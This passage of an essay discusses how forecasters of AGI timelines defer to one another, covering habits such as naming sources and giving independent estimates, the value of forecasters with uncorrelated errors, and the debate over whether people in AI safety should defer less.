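Clarke asked people to say whom they defer to. Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* expands this into a set of habits. People who repeat an idea should say where they got it, so that listeners don't count one source twice and can discard the claim if they know the source is bad. People who adjust their probability after hearing others should also give their original figure. Someone who can't defend a belief can name the person they trust on the subject and invite critics to argue with that person instead. They can also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such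 as a visible error in an important argument.

Benson-Tilsen also suggests relying on a weaker claim that needs no deference. For example, a student choosing between two courses may not need a median date. Suppose one course makes sense if AGI has at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2035. If the student can see good reasons to put the chance above 10%, the choice doesn't depend on whether Cotra or Kokotajlo is right about the median.

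Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether these habits make a group's timelines more accurate. They take little effort, and grouping by source is impossible without them. The main difficulty is that people often don't know where their views came from, as some of Clarke's respondents found. One AI safety researcher, who tries to state probabilities close to his own view to avoid starting cascades, says it is hard to separate that view fully from other people's because he formed it by talking to many people. A listener would still learn much more from a rough statement such as "2040 before I talked to anyone, 2035 now, mostly because of METR" than from "2035".

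Reporting only independent impressions would also be a mistake. A listener who hears only one person's forecast usually does better with the all-things-considered date, which draws on more information. Forecasters seldom know whether a listener will combine their date with other people's, so it makes sense to give both the independent and the all-things-considered date.

### Paying for rival models

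*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows mathematically that the best person to add to a crowd is the one who thinks most differently from its members, and that a less skilled person can be a better addition than a more skilled one.

Adding one forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can improve an average more than adding twenty whose errors are correlated, even if that one forecaster is less accurate. The average of the twenty forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.7 has a typical error of 8.5 years, and adding twenty more like them would reduce it only to 8.4. If a funder instead paid for one rival model whose errors were unrelated to theirs, giving it about a quarter of the weight would reduce the typical error to 7.4 years, even if the model's own typical error were 15 years, compared with 10 for each of the others.

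No funder can be sure in advance that a rival team's errors will be unrelated to the first team's. The rival may doubt METR's trend but still use the same estimates of computing power, or hire people who trained with the first team. A funder could ask applicants to list the inputs they share with existing models and favour those with the shortest lists. It shouldn't pay for a particular date, since a team that knows its funder wants 2060 can adjust the usual model to produce that date.

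Without such funding, people will probably do too little independent work, because copying a good timeline takes much less effort. *Tools for deferring gracefully* points out that investigating a question may not be worth one person's time even when the whole group would benefit.

### Whether people should defer less

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks people in AI safety should generally defer less. He argues that if everyone constantly adjusts to everyone else, they produce fewer new ideas, set off cascades, and end up with vaguer beliefs than the person who first had the idea. He thinks people should state their own views even if this makes what they say less accurate on average, because listeners learn more from it.

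Larsen would defer to people with a good record on the exact subject, to experts in fields such as mathematics where others can check the work, and to people who keep making arguments he can see are right. He thinks superforecasters don't meet these criteria on AI because they have repeatedly underestimated its progress, so their opinions should hardly change anyone's mind.

Someone replied to Larsen that nobody has a proven record in every subject that a forecast of AI's effects requires, including regulation and how fast businesses adopt new technology. If so, several partly independent opinions are probably better than one person's view, even an expert's. The same person also questioned whether thinking for oneself escapes groupthink, since people's circles affect which counterarguments they look for and what seems plausible to them. For example, a researcher who reads only colleagues'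 essays may reason carefully and still arrive at the view those colleagues already hold.

Research on averages mostly supports the defenders of deference. Davis-Stober and colleagues find that using a weighted average is almost always better than trying to pick the best member of a group, even when members are biased and their errors correlate, unless one can identify the best member with certainty. However, *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that the average was more accurate than every individual forecast in less than 2% of almost 10,000 cases from a survey of professional economic forecasters. Somebody nearly always did better, but that is little help to someone who must choose whom to believe in advance.

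These findings give listeners a reason to use the average, while Larsen is concerned with what speakers should contribute to it. The average needs to include people who haven't already adopted it, as the example with Dana shows. Both sides can therefore be mostly right if people do as Larsen's critic proposed, and argue from their own view but act on one that takes account of others' views. A researcher might tell colleagues "my own estimate is 2045", then plan a project that would still be useful if AGI came in 2035, because several people they trust expect it by then.

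Toby Ord recommends that people respond to disagreement by widening their distribution instead of choosing one forecast. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He notes that even forecasters known for early or late dates have wide distributions that overlap substantially. Combining whole distributions preserves the disagreement that an average of medians would hide. Someone who gives equal weight to forecasts of 60% and 20% for AGI by 2035 gets 40%, and can plan for both outcomes.

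Deferring less also takes time, and most people can't spend months on a question outside their own work. A biosecurity researcher who needs a rough date for a grant application does no harm by taking one from a good source and citing the source. The case for forecasting independently is much stronger for people whose dates others will copy, because their errors end up in those people's forecasts too. They also have the most reason to publish what they believed before they talked to each other.
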